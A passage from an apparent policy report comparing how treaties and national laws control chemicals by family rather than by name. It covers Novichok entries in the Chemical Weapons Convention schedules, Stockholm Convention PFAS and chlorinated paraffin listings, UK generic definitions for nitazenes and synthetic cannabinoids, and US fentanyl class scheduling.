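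Russia suggested merging the two texts, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed part. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records. The decision on the Russian text, OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), stresses the importance of updating the schedules to meet existing threats. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and added four entries to Schedule 1.

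| New entry | What it covers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1A13 | A large family of Novichok agents | Joint proposal, with a narrower Russian version |
| 1A14 | A second large family, which reportedly includes the Salisbury agent | Joint proposal, with a narrower Russian version |
| 1A15 | One further Novichok agent | Russian proposal |
| 1A16 | Two families of carbamates, an unrelated type of nerve agent | Russian proposal |

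The seven chemicals in Russia's narrower versions all fell within the joint proposal's families, so the OPCW needed no separate entries for them and added Russia's examples to the indicative lists. Entry 2B4 already covered part of the first family, the members with the smallest groups at one position. A clause in 2B4 gives Schedule 1 priority where the two overlap.

The new controls took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, more than twice as long as the fastest drug listings take from expert review to legal force. The controls covered several families at once, but states do not have to declare a facility under the new entries if they dismantled it before June 2020, as Costanzi and Koblentz point out. Former Soviet weapons scientists say that Novichoks came from a research centre at Shikhany, and Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. An earlier listing would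 have required a declaration while the buildings were still standing.

### The gap that remains

Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the amendment but thought it incomplete. They argued that entry 1A15, which names one chemical, should cover that chemical's whole family, just as the two entries before it cover families. Otherwise a weapons maker could produce a closely related chemical that Schedule 1 does not cover. They also wanted states to add one more Novichok family and to survey the known carbamates for others that the new entry had left out. The OPCW's guide of November 2024 still presents 1A15 as a single chemical.

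The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 soon supported their concern. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was related to the newly listed ones but outside every schedule. Kelle concludes from the case that no list will ever be complete. That is right, but it is not an argument against broader entries. An entry that covers a family can miss far fewer related chemicals than one that names a single chemical, even if some hazardous chemical will always have a different core structure.

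The case also shows that a better list can do little when a state is unwilling to cooperate. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions. Fifty-five states repeated the request in November, but nobody asked for a challenge inspection, which a state may not refuse. The ban already covered the chemical, so its absence from the schedules was not the obstacle. Kelle recommended that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

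### The Australia Group's list of names

The Australia Group lists many of the same chemicals individually rather than by family. It is an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls, so that a weapons programme refused by one supplier cannot simply buy from another. In 2023, its list of chemical weapons precursors had 89 entries, each giving the name and registry number of one chemical.

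Only one of the ten molecules in entry 2B10 was on that list, both as the chemical itself and as one of its salts. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of another of the ten. Syria had trouble obtaining the listed precursor in 2002, and Costanzi and colleagues suggest that it may have turned to the unlisted chemical for that reason. The family entry covered both chemicals, but Syria had no duty to declare either until it joined the convention.

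This is the clearest example of a substitute that a class entry covered and a named list missed. It is weaker evidence that a class entry would have stopped Syria, because the purchasing trouble is only a possible reason for the switch, and Syria may have made the precursor itself, in which case there would have been no export to control. National law may also be broader than the group's list. The United States and the European Union have written the convention's schedules into their export controls, and Costanzi and colleagues note that these laws cover the chemical Syria declared.

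The group's response to Salisbury shows the same limitation. Soon after the 2019 decisions, it added 24 Novichok precursors by name, which the convention itself had not done. These correspond only to agents with small alkyl groups, while entries 1A13 and 1A14 cover groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Some combinations of small groups are also missing. Four of the missing chemicals have no registry numbers because nobody has ever reported making them, so a list that identifies every chemical by its registry number cannot include them.

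Nevertheless, the group has good reasons for using names. Its list is for customs and licensing officers, who are rarely chemists and have to clear goods quickly. The convention's schedules are mainly for OPCW inspectors and officials, who can read a structural definition. An officer checking a shipping document against entry 2B10 would not find the name or number of the chemical Syria declared. Names also let a small exporter check its own products without hiring a chemist.

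The group can also update its list more easily, because it has far fewer members than the convention and they mostly agree with one another. It has used this freedom to control chemicals that the schedules omit. Before the Novichok additions, 25 of the 65 precursors on its list were on no schedule. However, the list still misses relatives of the chemicals it names.

Costanzi and colleagues want the group to adopt family entries for some of its precursors and give officers software that checks a chemical against them. They suggest a trial with the Novichok precursors. These have no significant commercial use, and laboratories mostly buy them in small amounts for research, so a mistaken match would delay few shipments. The change would be harder to justify for precursors with a large lawful trade, because every mistaken match could hold up an ordinary order.

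## How the Stockholm Convention lists groups of persistent chemicals

The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants also lists whole families of chemicals. These families are harder to describe than nerve agents because factories usually make them as mixtures of many related molecules. Some of the pollutants also form only when a different chemical breaks down after leaving the factory.

Governments adopted the convention in 2001 with twelve pollutants on its lists, and it now has 186 parties. A review committee of 31 experts examines each proposed chemical (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, 2025). The experts ask whether the chemical persists in the environment, builds up in living things, travels long distances and causes harm. If they recommend listing it, the Conference of the Parties decides. Parties must end production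 and use of chemicals listed in the convention's Annex A, apart from specific exemptions.

### Why these chemicals come as mixtures

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) have carbon chains in which fluorine replaces some or all of the hydrogen. Carbon-fluorine bonds are very strong, so the fluorinated part of the molecule hardly breaks down in nature. It also repels water, oil and dirt, which makes PFAS useful in textiles, food packaging and fire-fighting foam. One common manufacturing process builds the chains two carbon atoms at a time and produces a range of lengths. Companies attach these chains to other chemical groups to make many products.

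Chlorinated paraffins make plastics flexible and help lubricate metal as machines cut or shape it. Manufacturers make them by adding chlorine to a petroleum product that contains straight hydrocarbon chains of several lengths. The chlorine replaces hydrogen at many different positions along the chains, so the result can contain thousands of different molecules. The trade describes it by its range of chain lengths and its average chlorine content. Listing each molecule by name would be useless, since nobody has isolated most of them.

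### Acids, salts and what breaks down into them

The three most recent PFAS entries each cover an acid, its salts and "related compounds". The salts are included because an acid and its salts release the same fluorinated ion in water. Related compounds are those that can break down into the listed acid. One entry also covers a range of chain lengths.

This last device deals with chemicals such as the fluorotelomer alcohols, which manufacturers use to make stain-resistant coatings. Each has a fluorinated carbon chain with a short fluorine-free section at one end. Bacteria and reactions in the air break down the fluorine-free section and can turn the rest into an acid such as PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid). If the parties had banned only PFOA, it would have kept forming from these alcohols.

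| Entry | Acids covered | Related compounds covered |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA (2019) | One acid with eight carbon atoms, including branched forms | Any substance that degrades to PFOA, including those with a C₇F₁₅ group attached to carbon |
| PFHxS (2022) | One sulfonic acid with six carbon atoms, including branched forms | Any substance that contains C₆F₁₃SO₂ and potentially degrades to PFHxS |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (2025) | Acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms | Any precursor that has a chain of 8 to 20 fluorinated carbon atoms and may transform into one of the acids |

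The PFHxS wording appears in the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), and the long-chain wording in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025).

The breakdown test differs in each entry. For PFHxS, a substance must contain a particular group of atoms and have the potential to degrade, so a chemist can rule out most substances from their structure alone. The PFOA entry is broader because it covers anything that degrades to PFOA, including but not limited to substances with the C₇F₁₅ group. None of the three entries specifies how much of a substance has to break down, or how quickly. Regulators therefore don't have to prove the rate of breakdown in every soil and climate, but there can be disputes over whether an entry covers substances that release only a trace of the acid.

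The PFHxS entry has no exclusions, but the PFOA entry excludes several substances, including polymers with very long fluorinated chains, PFOS (a related acid that the parties had listed in 2009) and acids with longer chains than PFOA. The 2025 entry covers many of those longer acids, namely those with the formula CₙF₂ₙ₊₁COOH where *n* is from 8 to 20. PFOA has the same formula with *n* = 7, so the new entry starts with the acid one carbon atom longer than PFOA.

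Some precursors would fit both entries. For example, a fluorotelomer alcohol with eight fluorinated carbon atoms contains the C₇F₁₅ group and has a chain long enough for the 2025 entry. The 2025 text excludes PFOA and its related compounds so that no substance is subject to two sets of exemptions.

Whether the PFOA entry covers a chemical can depend on one atom. The entry also excludes eight-carbon fluorinated chains attached directly to fluorine, chlorine or bromine, but not those attached to iodine. Drug companies use the bromine compound, known as PFOB, to make inhalers, and a Japanese manufacturer makes it from the iodine compound. PFOB is therefore excluded, but the iodine compound is covered and needs an exemption. Seven parties have registered to use this exemption, which must end by 2036. The industry told the review committee that inhaler production uses about 15 tons of PFOB a year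 and releases less than 6 grams of the iodine compound.

### What a percentage boundary leaves out

The parties listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2017. The entry covers straight chains of 10 to 13 carbon atoms with "a content of chlorine greater than 48 per cent by weight", so it excludes a product with exactly 48 per cent. It also gives six registry numbers as examples of substances that "may contain" these paraffins. Listings normally do not cover chemicals that occur only as unintentional trace contaminants, but a note removes this exception for mixtures that contain 1 per cent or more of short-chain chlorinated paraffins.

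A percentage is a convenient test for a product that companies already sell by its chlorine content. But the percentage is an average, so a product just below the limit can contain many molecules above it. A manufacturer might also bring a product below the limit by adding slightly less chlorine.

In 2025 the parties dealt with this problem when they listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which have 14 to 17 carbon atoms. They wrote two definitions, and the listing applies if either is met. The first covers chlorination levels of at least 45 per cent. The second covers mixtures containing molecules with 14 or 15 carbon atoms and at least five chlorine atoms, or 16 or 17 carbon atoms and at least six chlorine atoms. The review committee had recommended using only the first as the definition and putting the molecular formulas in a separate note.

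The atomic weights show how the two definitions fit together.

| Carbon atoms in chain | Chlorine by weight, one atom below the minimum | Chlorine by weight at the minimum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 42.2% | 47.8% |
| 15 | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| 16 | 44.5% | 49.1% |
| 17 | 43.0% | 47.6% |

In every row, the minimum is the smallest number of chlorine atoms that takes the molecule past 45 per cent. The second definition therefore applies the 45 per cent line to each molecule instead of the whole product. Take a product made of 80 kilograms of the 14-carbon molecule with four chlorine atoms and 20 kilograms of the one with five. Its average chlorine content is

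0.8 × 42.2% + 0.2 × 47.8% ≈ 43.3%.

A fifth of this product consists of molecules above the threshold. A test of the average would miss it, but the second definition covers it.

Read strictly, the second definition would also cover a product containing a tiny amount of these molecules. The parties therefore kept the allowance for unintentional traces, except in any substance or mixture where the molecules together exceed 3 per cent by weight. Members of the review committee recalled that the parties had chosen this figure to make ratification easier, and one said it reflected what production processes could achieve. The parties will review the limit regularly, aiming to lower it. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, wants 0.1 per cent, while India's member of the committee thought the review should focus on extending exemptions.

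The new entry still leaves out branched chains and molecules with fewer chlorine atoms. It also leaves out chains of 18 or more carbon atoms, but a product made mostly of these long chains can be covered if it contains enough of the listed molecules. This makes the entry hard to apply. An aerospace trade body told the committee it had identified 82 registry numbers to ask suppliers about, as well as long-chain products that might contain medium-chain paraffins. Carmakers said suppliers resisted their questions and had no legal duty to track the long-chain products. The parties encouraged governments to require manufacturers to disclose how much of the listed molecules their products contain, or how much of the relevant chain lengths was in the raw material.

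These entries reduce over-inclusion mostly by exempting particular uses, whereas the chemical weapons schedules exempt particular chemicals. Medium-chain paraffins may remain in certain metalworking fluids until 2036 and in some replacement parts until 2041. Such exemptions help when a listed chemical is hazardous but users cannot yet replace it. But the uses have to be known, and many emerged only at the 2025 conference, after the committee had finished its review. Defence industries in particular had not supplied information earlier. The campaign network IPEN complained that governments had added exemptions "just in case", and China's committee member agreed that uncertainty about future needs might explain some of the requests.

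The United Nations notified governments of the 2025 listings on 16 December 2025. The listings take effect on 16 December 2026, except for parties that opt out and those that have chosen to accept each new listing separately.

### Indicative lists and their legal weight

Manufacturers cannot easily check their stock for every substance that may transform into a listed acid, so the review committee keeps an indicative list for each of the three PFAS entries, with the names and registry numbers of substances it covers. A small working group drafts the lists between the committee's yearly meetings, and governments, companies and campaigners send in comments.

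The indicative lists are not binding. According to the UK government's *Call for comments on indicative lists for long-chain PFCAs, PFOA and PFHxS*, they are not exhaustive, and the entry in Annex A remains the main reference. The POPs Review Committee "takes note" of them in its decision. A substance can therefore be banned without being on an indicative list, and including a substance by mistake does not ban it.

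Some governments worry that the lists will carry more weight in practice. At the committee's 2025 meeting, Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, asked whether they were part of the convention and whether the Conference of the Parties had to adopt them. He pointed out that some substances appeared on the lists for both PFOA and the long-chain acids, which could confuse governments and lead to accusations of non-compliance. The chair and the Swiss member replied that the duty comes from the definition, and that the lists only help parties apply that definition. Xiao also objected to a list for PFOS, whose entry he considered clear enough, and the committee removed the reference to that list from its decision.

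His concern about practical weight was reasonable, because a national regulator may simply copy a list of registry numbers into law. One number on the draft long-chain list, 86508-42-1, covers fluorinated compounds with anything from 5 to 18 carbon atoms. The committee had already found that some commercial products sold under it contain nothing that meets the definition. In *Responses received and government response* (2025), published by Defra, the British environment ministry, the manufacturer AGC Chemicals Europe and the Chemical Industries Association warned that governments might ban those products too, and asked for a footnote telling governments to check what a product contains. The UK included their comments in its own submission to the committee. This problem is the opposite of the one with sarin, where relying on a single registry number could miss some forms of the chemical.

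The committee keeps revising the lists because the entries are open-ended and the lists are meant to include precursors that chemists have not yet made. Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls each one a "living list" of all theoretically possible substances. Revisions also correct mistakes and add registry numbers, which industry wants so it can search supply chains. Other requests have been harder to meet. A plastics trade body asked for standard laboratory methods, and Kenya's member asked for the uses of each substance, which the Swiss member called an impossible task.

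Defra's *Call for comments on a revised indicative list for long-chain PFCAs* (2026) gave British companies from 9 March to 1 May to comment on a new draft. All three lists were on the committee's agenda again when it met in Rome from 21 to 25 September, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

### Replacing one chain length with another

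Critics of listing one subgroup at a time argue that it encourages companies to switch to the most similar unlisted chemical. IPEN's *UN Expert Committee Recommends Global Bans on Highly Toxic Chemicals* welcomed the move towards listing groups because it should reduce such "regrettable" substitution. Chemical companies generally make these switches openly, and sometimes with regulators' encouragement, unlike drug makers who alter a molecule to escape prosecution.

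The history of the chlorinated paraffins supports the critics well. The committee began work on a risk profile for the short-chain group in 2006, but the parties did not list it until 2017. They listed the medium-chain group in 2025. The exemptions for both groups include metalworking, leather treatment, adhesives and flexible PVC, so their uses overlap closely. A company that stopped using short-chain paraffins for one of these purposes could often switch to medium-chain ones, which the committee later found to be persistent organic pollutants as well. The long-chain group is now the obvious next substitute, and no listing covers it as a group.

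Manufacturers replaced some PFAS with others, and regulators later acted against several of the replacements. In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, and it later moved to a related acid with four carbon atoms. Some other manufacturers replaced PFOS with PFHxS, which has six. From 2006, eight large companies worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency to phase out PFOA and longer acids by 2015, and much of the industry moved to six-carbon chemistry. Other firms replaced PFOA with molecules with oxygen atoms in the chain, such as GenX. The EU has since classed GenX and 3M's four-carbon acid as substances of very high concern, and in 2024 it restricted many uses of the six-carbon replacement for PFOA.

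Industry therefore moved mainly towards shorter chains. Most of that movement began before the treaty listed PFOA in 2019, so the treaty did not cause it, but narrow national rules and voluntary phase-outs had the same effect that critics expect from narrow listings. Companies were already abandoning the long-chain acids, so the 2025 entry mostly covers old products, replacement parts and remaining producers. It prevents a return to longer chains, but after it takes effect the convention will still cover no perfluorocarboxylic acids with seven or fewer carbon atoms, only longer ones with 8 to 21. Among the sulfonic acids, it covers those with six and eight carbon atoms but not the one with seven.

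The shorter substitutes tend to build up less in the body than PFOA, but they last just as long, move easily through water, and are hard to remove from it. The switch was still a poor outcome if a better material was available.

Listing a wider class would have helped most with chlorinated paraffins, because the likely substitute was easy to predict. It would not guarantee a safe replacement, since companies can also switch to another chemical family, and it requires evidence about little-studied members of the class. The committee's 2026 agenda included two flame retardants that raise the same problem in another family. One, DBDPE, closely resembles a flame retardant listed in 2017, and the other has replaced several listed ones. Both are widely used in plastics and were only at the first stage of review, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic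 Pollutants Review Committee*.

### One class for all PFAS

Some regulators prefer to treat PFAS as a single class. In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a broad structural definition. Under this definition, with a few exceptions, a chemical is a PFAS if it contains at least one carbon atom on which fluorine has replaced all the hydrogen (CF₃ or CF₂). The OECD's 2018 working definition generally required at least three such carbon atoms in a row.

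The change greatly enlarged the class. In 2018 the OECD listed about 4,700 registry numbers for PFAS. By 2023 PubChem, a public database of chemical structures, held about seven million structures that fitted the 2021 definition. The two figures come from different sources, and many of the seven million structures appear only in patents or research records, so the difference does not show how many more PFAS industry makes than people thought. The new definition also brings in some very different chemicals, such as the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac), which contains a single CF₃ group. The OECD said that its definition describes chemical structure and does not indicate whether a substance is harmful.

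Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used almost the same definition in January 2023, when they proposed an EU restriction on making, selling and using PFAS. They left out certain small structures that break down completely in the environment, whereas the Stockholm entries use breakdown as a reason to include substances in a class. The proposal also exempts the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which other laws govern. It would ban other uses after a transition period, with extra time where alternatives are not ready.

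The first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. In August 2025 the sponsors published a revised version that assessed eight more sectors and considered letting some uses continue under strict emission controls. The European Chemicals Agency plans for its scientific committees to finish their evaluation by the end of 2026. The universal restriction is still a proposal in December 2026, because the European Commission must then draft the legal text and member states must vote on it.

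Industry's main objection is that members of the class differ too much in hazard for one rule. Producers of fluoropolymers, such as the non-stick coating PTFE, argue that these molecules are too large to enter living cells. That is a good reason to think a finished pan is less dangerous than PFOA in drinking water, but a weaker reason to exempt the production and disposal of fluoropolymers as well as their use, because factories have used PFOA and its substitutes to make them and have released those chemicals into rivers.

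The case for one class relies mainly on persistence. If a chemical or its breakdown product lasts for centuries, its concentration rises as long as people keep releasing it, and it is hard to remove if it later proves toxic. Missing a hazard then does much more harm than unnecessarily restricting a coating that has a good alternative. Where there is no good alternative, as in some medical devices and computer chips, a restriction may do more harm than the chemical. A single class is therefore defensible only with exemptions for such uses, and the 2025 conference showed how hard it is to collect the necessary information.

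A single class would be harder to justify under the Stockholm Convention, because persistence is only one of its four criteria. The committee's recent review of dioxins and furans containing bromine, which form as by-products of burning and recycling, illustrates the difficulty. The group has up to 4,200 possible members, only some of which have been tested. The drafters filled the gaps using data on similar chlorinated compounds already listed, a method called read-across. Most committee members accepted this in 2025, but those from China and India considered the evidence too weak, and the committee postponed its decision. An American observer suggested limiting the group to molecules with at least four chlorine or bromine atoms, for which the evidence is stronger.

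## Generic drug definitions in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has controlled whole families of drugs by chemical structure since the 1970s, using entries that British officials call generic definitions. These work much like the family entries in the chemical weapons schedules, but they belong to criminal law, so a drafting error can have serious consequences for individuals. Possessing a drug in Class A, the category for the most harmful drugs, carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison, and supplying one carries up to life.

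### Class entries in the Misuse of Drugs Act

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts controlled drugs into Classes A, B and C, which determine the maximum penalties. In each class, the Act lists drugs by name and then gives any generic definitions. Separate regulations set out who may lawfully handle each drug. The circular *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2024* (2025), from the Home Office (the interior ministry), explains that Schedule 1 of those regulations covers drugs with no recognised medical value and that anyone who wants to work with them needs a Home Office licence.

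Before changing the lists, ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), an independent body of experts. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve an order, which the Privy Council makes. This can take several months, according to the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines* (2026). The same procedure applies whether the order adds a single name or a definition that covers thousands of chemicals, so ministers have a reason to cover likely variants in the same order.

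The government introduced the first broad definitions in 1977, when it added families of phenethylamines and tryptamines, which include many hallucinogens. MDMA belonged to one of these families, so it was a Class A drug in Britain years before it became popular there as ecstasy, and nine years before the United Nations listed it by name. The 1977 wording did not cover some closely related drugs, and a 2001 order added about three dozen of them individually.

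The government added a generic definition of fentanyls in 1986 and one of synthetic cannabinoids in 2009. In April 2010 it defined the cathinones, a family of stimulants that includes mephedrone. Dealers were soon selling naphyrone, which the new definition did not cover, so in July the government extended the controls to naphyrone and related compounds.

### How the nitazene definition works

Chemists developed the nitazenes as painkillers in the 1950s, but no company marketed them. Laboratories found one of them, isotonitazene, in at least 24 people who died in the UK in 2021, usually along with other drugs. In July 2022 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended controlling the known nitazenes by name and consulting on a generic definition for variants that might appear later.

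The definition starts from a parent molecule, 2-(2-benzyl-benzimidazol-1-yl)ethanamine, which has three parts. The first is benzimidazole, a pair of joined rings containing two nitrogen atoms. The other two are attached to it. One is a short side chain with another nitrogen atom at its end, and the other is a benzyl group, a six-carbon (phenyl) ring with one linking carbon atom.

The choice of parent does much to prevent over-inclusion. The ACMD warned that a generic definition must not cover several ordinary medicines that also contain the benzimidazole rings, including omeprazole for stomach acid and candesartan for high blood pressure. They are outside the class because it includes only compounds with all three parts of the parent, joined at particular places.

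The definition then gives a numbered list of permitted modifications to the parent. The version that became law has seven, including changes to the nitrogen at the end of the side chain, the phenyl ring, two positions on the benzimidazole and the linking carbon atom. One molecule can combine several of these changes. Isotonitazene, for example, differs from the parent at the nitrogen, the phenyl ring and the benzimidazole. To decide whether a compound is in the class, a chemist compares it with the parent and checks whether every difference is on the list.

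Two of the seven clauses are enough to show how quickly the class grows. One permits alkyl groups of up to three carbon atoms on the side chain's nitrogen atom. This gives five choices (hydrogen or one of four alkyl groups) at each of two interchangeable positions, or 5 × 6/2 = 15 arrangements, leaving out the rings and other groups that the clause also allows. Another clause permits ten groups, counting the four common halogens separately, at either of two positions on the benzimidazole. With at most one such group, there are 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 arrangements. Together, the two clauses give

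15 × 21 = 315

molecules, including the parent itself, before anyone changes the benzyl group.

The definition also sets a maximum molecular mass of 500 atomic mass units. (A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units.) The parent has a mass of about 251 and isotonitazene about 411, so the limit leaves room for substantial additions. It is needed because the clauses do not limit the size of every addition. One, for example, lets the side chain's nitrogen form part of a ring of any size. The limit makes the class finite and excludes large molecules that contain the parent structure but are more likely to have unrelated uses. Anyone who knows a compound's formula can apply this threshold by adding up atomic weights.

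The addenda do not explain why the ACMD chose 500. The figure may come from drug chemists, who often use it as a rough upper limit for molecules that the body absorbs well when swallowed.

### Six addenda in three years

The ACMD began revising its advice on nitazenes before the generic definition became law. It published six addenda between December 2022 and October 2025, four of which changed the proposed wording.

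| Addendum | New compounds outside the wording | Change to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| First, December 2022 | None (the draft already covered N-desethyl isotonitazene) | None |
| Second, October 2023 | Ethyleneoxynitazene (the draft covered three others) | None yet |
| Third, December 2023 | None | Covers relatives of ethyleneoxynitazene, with precautionary changes to match other countries' definitions |
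| Fourth, April 2024 | Methylenedioxynitazene | Adds a clause for this compound and its relatives |
| Fifth, November 2024 | Aminoisotonitazene | Permits an amino group on the benzimidazole and, as a precaution, a carbamoyl group on the linking carbon |
| Sixth, October 2025 | Ethylene etonitazene and ethylene isotonitazepyne | Covers compounds with a longer link to the phenyl ring |

The government controlled 14 nitazenes by name in March 2024. The generic definition took effect on 15 January 2025, two and a half years after the ACMD first proposed one. It used the April 2024 wording from ACMD (2024), so it omitted the changes that ACMD (2024) had recommended in November. Two weeks after the definition took effect, ministers agreed to consult on those changes (Home Office, *Government response to the ACMD on fifth addendum on nitazenes*, 2025).

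The government accepted the sixth addendum in December 2025 and promised a single consultation on both sets of changes, followed by legislation, according to the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025). The wider text does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, more than two years after the fifth addendum. Meanwhile, selling an unlisted nitazene as a drug is probably still an offence under the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, although that act carries lower penalties and does not generally punish possession.

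This record can make the definition look less effective than it is. The addenda discuss nine newly reported compounds, and the draft definition at the time covered four of them. But once the ACMD had proposed a definition, it had little reason to write an addendum about a compound the definition already covered. Its later addenda therefore report mainly compounds that the definition missed, and they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

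The Commission on Narcotic Drugs needed separate reviews and votes to control metonitazepyne in 2025 and isotonitazepyne in 2026. The United Kingdom had not named either substance in its March 2024 order, but both fit the generic definition that took effect in January 2025, so neither needed a new British order. On this evidence, the generic definition reduced the number of amendments but did not end the need for them.

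At least one omission involved a drug that was already known. ACMD's original report of July 2022 listed aminoisotonitazene among nine nitazenes that countries had reported to the United Nations. The proposed definition still left it out until laboratories detected it in the UK, perhaps because it had ranked among the weaker nitazenes in laboratory tests. Routinely checking each draft against every compound on record would have caught this omission, but not the omission of drugs that appeared later.

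The ACMD could have proposed broader wording from the start. That would have been fairly safe for nitazenes because they have almost no lawful trade. Britain issued 26,000 licences to import or export controlled drugs in one year, of which five involved etonitazene and two involved clonitazene, the two nitazenes then controlled by name. The quantities were consistent with use as laboratory reference samples. Equally broad wording would be much riskier for a family of drugs that resembles compounds in wide use.

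### The definition that covered too much

Synthetic cannabinoids, often sold as "Spice", are laboratory-made drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. According to the ACMD's *Annual Report*, the council recommended a generic definition because manufacturers can change one part of the molecule to produce a new substance. New products appeared that were outside both the 2009 definition and a second one added in 2013, so the government adopted a much broader one in December 2016.

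The new definition treated a known cannabinoid as four linked parts and listed replacements for each, so it covered a very large number of combinations. The drafters foresaw some of the unintended coverage and excluded several medicines by name, including the cholesterol drug atorvastatin.

The drafters could not name research compounds that they did not know about. Drug companies and universities keep large collections of chemicals to test as possible medicines, and researchers found that the definition covered many that nobody had any reason to misuse. These became Class B drugs in Schedule 1 of the regulations, so laboratories needed a licence to keep them. Laboratories also had to search their collections by structure to find out which compounds the law covered. The government narrowed the definition in 2019.

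Parliament approved the definition in 2016. It was clear enough for any chemist to apply, but it was too broad, and this mainly burdened people who were trying to obey the law. A university may stop working on a promising chemical because the licence is too much trouble. An exemption for research compounds does not benefit Spice dealers.

Narrowing the definition did not remove the burden on research. In 2021 the ACMD was still advising on ways to reduce barriers to research on synthetic cannabinoids. In December 2023 it recommended exempting universities, hospitals and clinical studies, with some conditions, from needing a licence to work with Schedule 1 drugs. The government accepted most of its recommendations in principle in July 2025. Exempting trusted users rather than compounds avoids the need to predict which members of a class will prove useful, but a small company outside the exemption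 would still need a licence.

Since 2016, the cannabinoid controls have needed both narrowing and widening. The narrower British definition did not cover Cumyl-PeGaClone, a synthetic cannabinoid listed by the United Nations. In May 2023 the ACMD recommended widening the definition to include it and other recent synthetic cannabinoids. The government controlled Cumyl-PeGaClone by name in March 2024.

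### Asking who uses the chemicals

Consultation is the main safeguard against another error of this kind. Before enacting the nitazene definition, the Home Office asked selected academics and chemical and pharmaceutical companies whether any compound it covered had a lawful use. They mentioned only possible research, which a licence could permit, and did not mention any disproportionate effect on business. The Home Office therefore left the ACMD's wording unchanged, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2024).

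According to the memorandum, the government also will not publish its response to the consultation, because it was targeted and technical. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many organisations replied, or whether they searched their collections or answered from memory. This matters because the 2016 definition caused trouble mainly through compounds that their owners did not think of as drugs. Even a thorough consultation can identify only present uses.

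In 2025 the ACMD recommended widening the cathinone definition to include selected psychoactive cathinones that the existing text did not cover. The consultation again found no lawful uses. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, accepted the change on 7 September 2026 and promised to put draft legislation before Parliament "as a matter of urgency" (Jones, 2026, *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD*). She wrote that these drugs were causing harm, particularly in North Staffordshire, where people sell some of them as "monkey dust". Drugs already within the cathinone definition will stay in Class B.

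### Names first, then a class

The nitazene definition does not cover the orphines, which are opioids with a different core. Orphines were involved in more than 15 confirmed deaths in England between spring 2025 and April 2026. The ACMD links their spread to suppliers' search for alternatives as international controls on fentanyls and nitazenes tighten. In 2022, when brorphine was the only orphine known to be in circulation, the ACMD had advised considering a generic definition if others appeared.

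ACMD (2026) proposed two definitions, one for each of the two core structures found in orphines. German law covers both with a single entry based on two diagrams, but the council thought that a similar entry in words would be long and confusing. Its proposals include some modifications from the German text that nobody has yet reported in an orphine, which the council conceded might seem unnecessary for now. Unlike the nitazene definition, the proposed definitions have no limit on molecular mass.

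Medicines are a greater concern with orphines than they were with nitazenes, because some antipsychotics and the anti-sickness drug domperidone contain a core found in many orphines. The ACMD described its definitions as "lengthy and broad", and suggested excluding by name any licensed medicine that turned out to fall within them. The British medicines regulator had no record of clinical trials or licence applications for the orphines in the ACMD's report.

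The government accepted both definitions in May 2026 but first made a temporary order covering seven orphines by name. The order took effect on 11 June, six weeks after the ACMD's report. The ACMD had recommended limiting the order to these seven named drugs because the evidence of immediate danger was strongest for them, according to the Home Office's *Circular 002/2026* (2026). Three had been involved in deaths in the UK, and the other four were on sale in the European Union.

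Britain thus dealt with orphines as it had with nitazenes, first naming the drugs already in circulation and leaving the wider class for later legislation. This approach is sensible because a short list needs less checking for accidental effects on medicine and research. But a temporary order lasts only a year and does not make simple possession an offence. In the debate on the orphine order, recorded in Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026), Jones said that the generic definitions would help to cover new orphines as people made them. She gave no date for the legislation, but promised to complete it well before the order expires in June 2027.

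## Class control of fentanyl-related substances in the United States

The United States adopted a structural definition for relatives of fentanyl in 2018. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) based its wording on Britain's 1986 definition, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Fentanyl itself is an approved painkiller, 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and is in Schedule II of the Controlled Substances Act so that doctors can use it. The class went into Schedule I, the strictest of the five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, but most members of the class have not been tested for either property.

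### From single names to a class

Fentanyl analogues, which are close chemical relatives of fentanyl, were on the illicit market by 1985, and a new series of them began with acetyl fentanyl in 2013. From 2015 to 1 February 2018, DEA placed 17 analogues in Schedule I individually, and its reviews of them found at least 492 overdose deaths, according to DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). On 6 February 2018, the agency issued a temporary order covering the remaining analogues as a class. Before that, prosecutors could act against an unlisted analogue only through the Federal Analogue Act, which relies on a similarity test.

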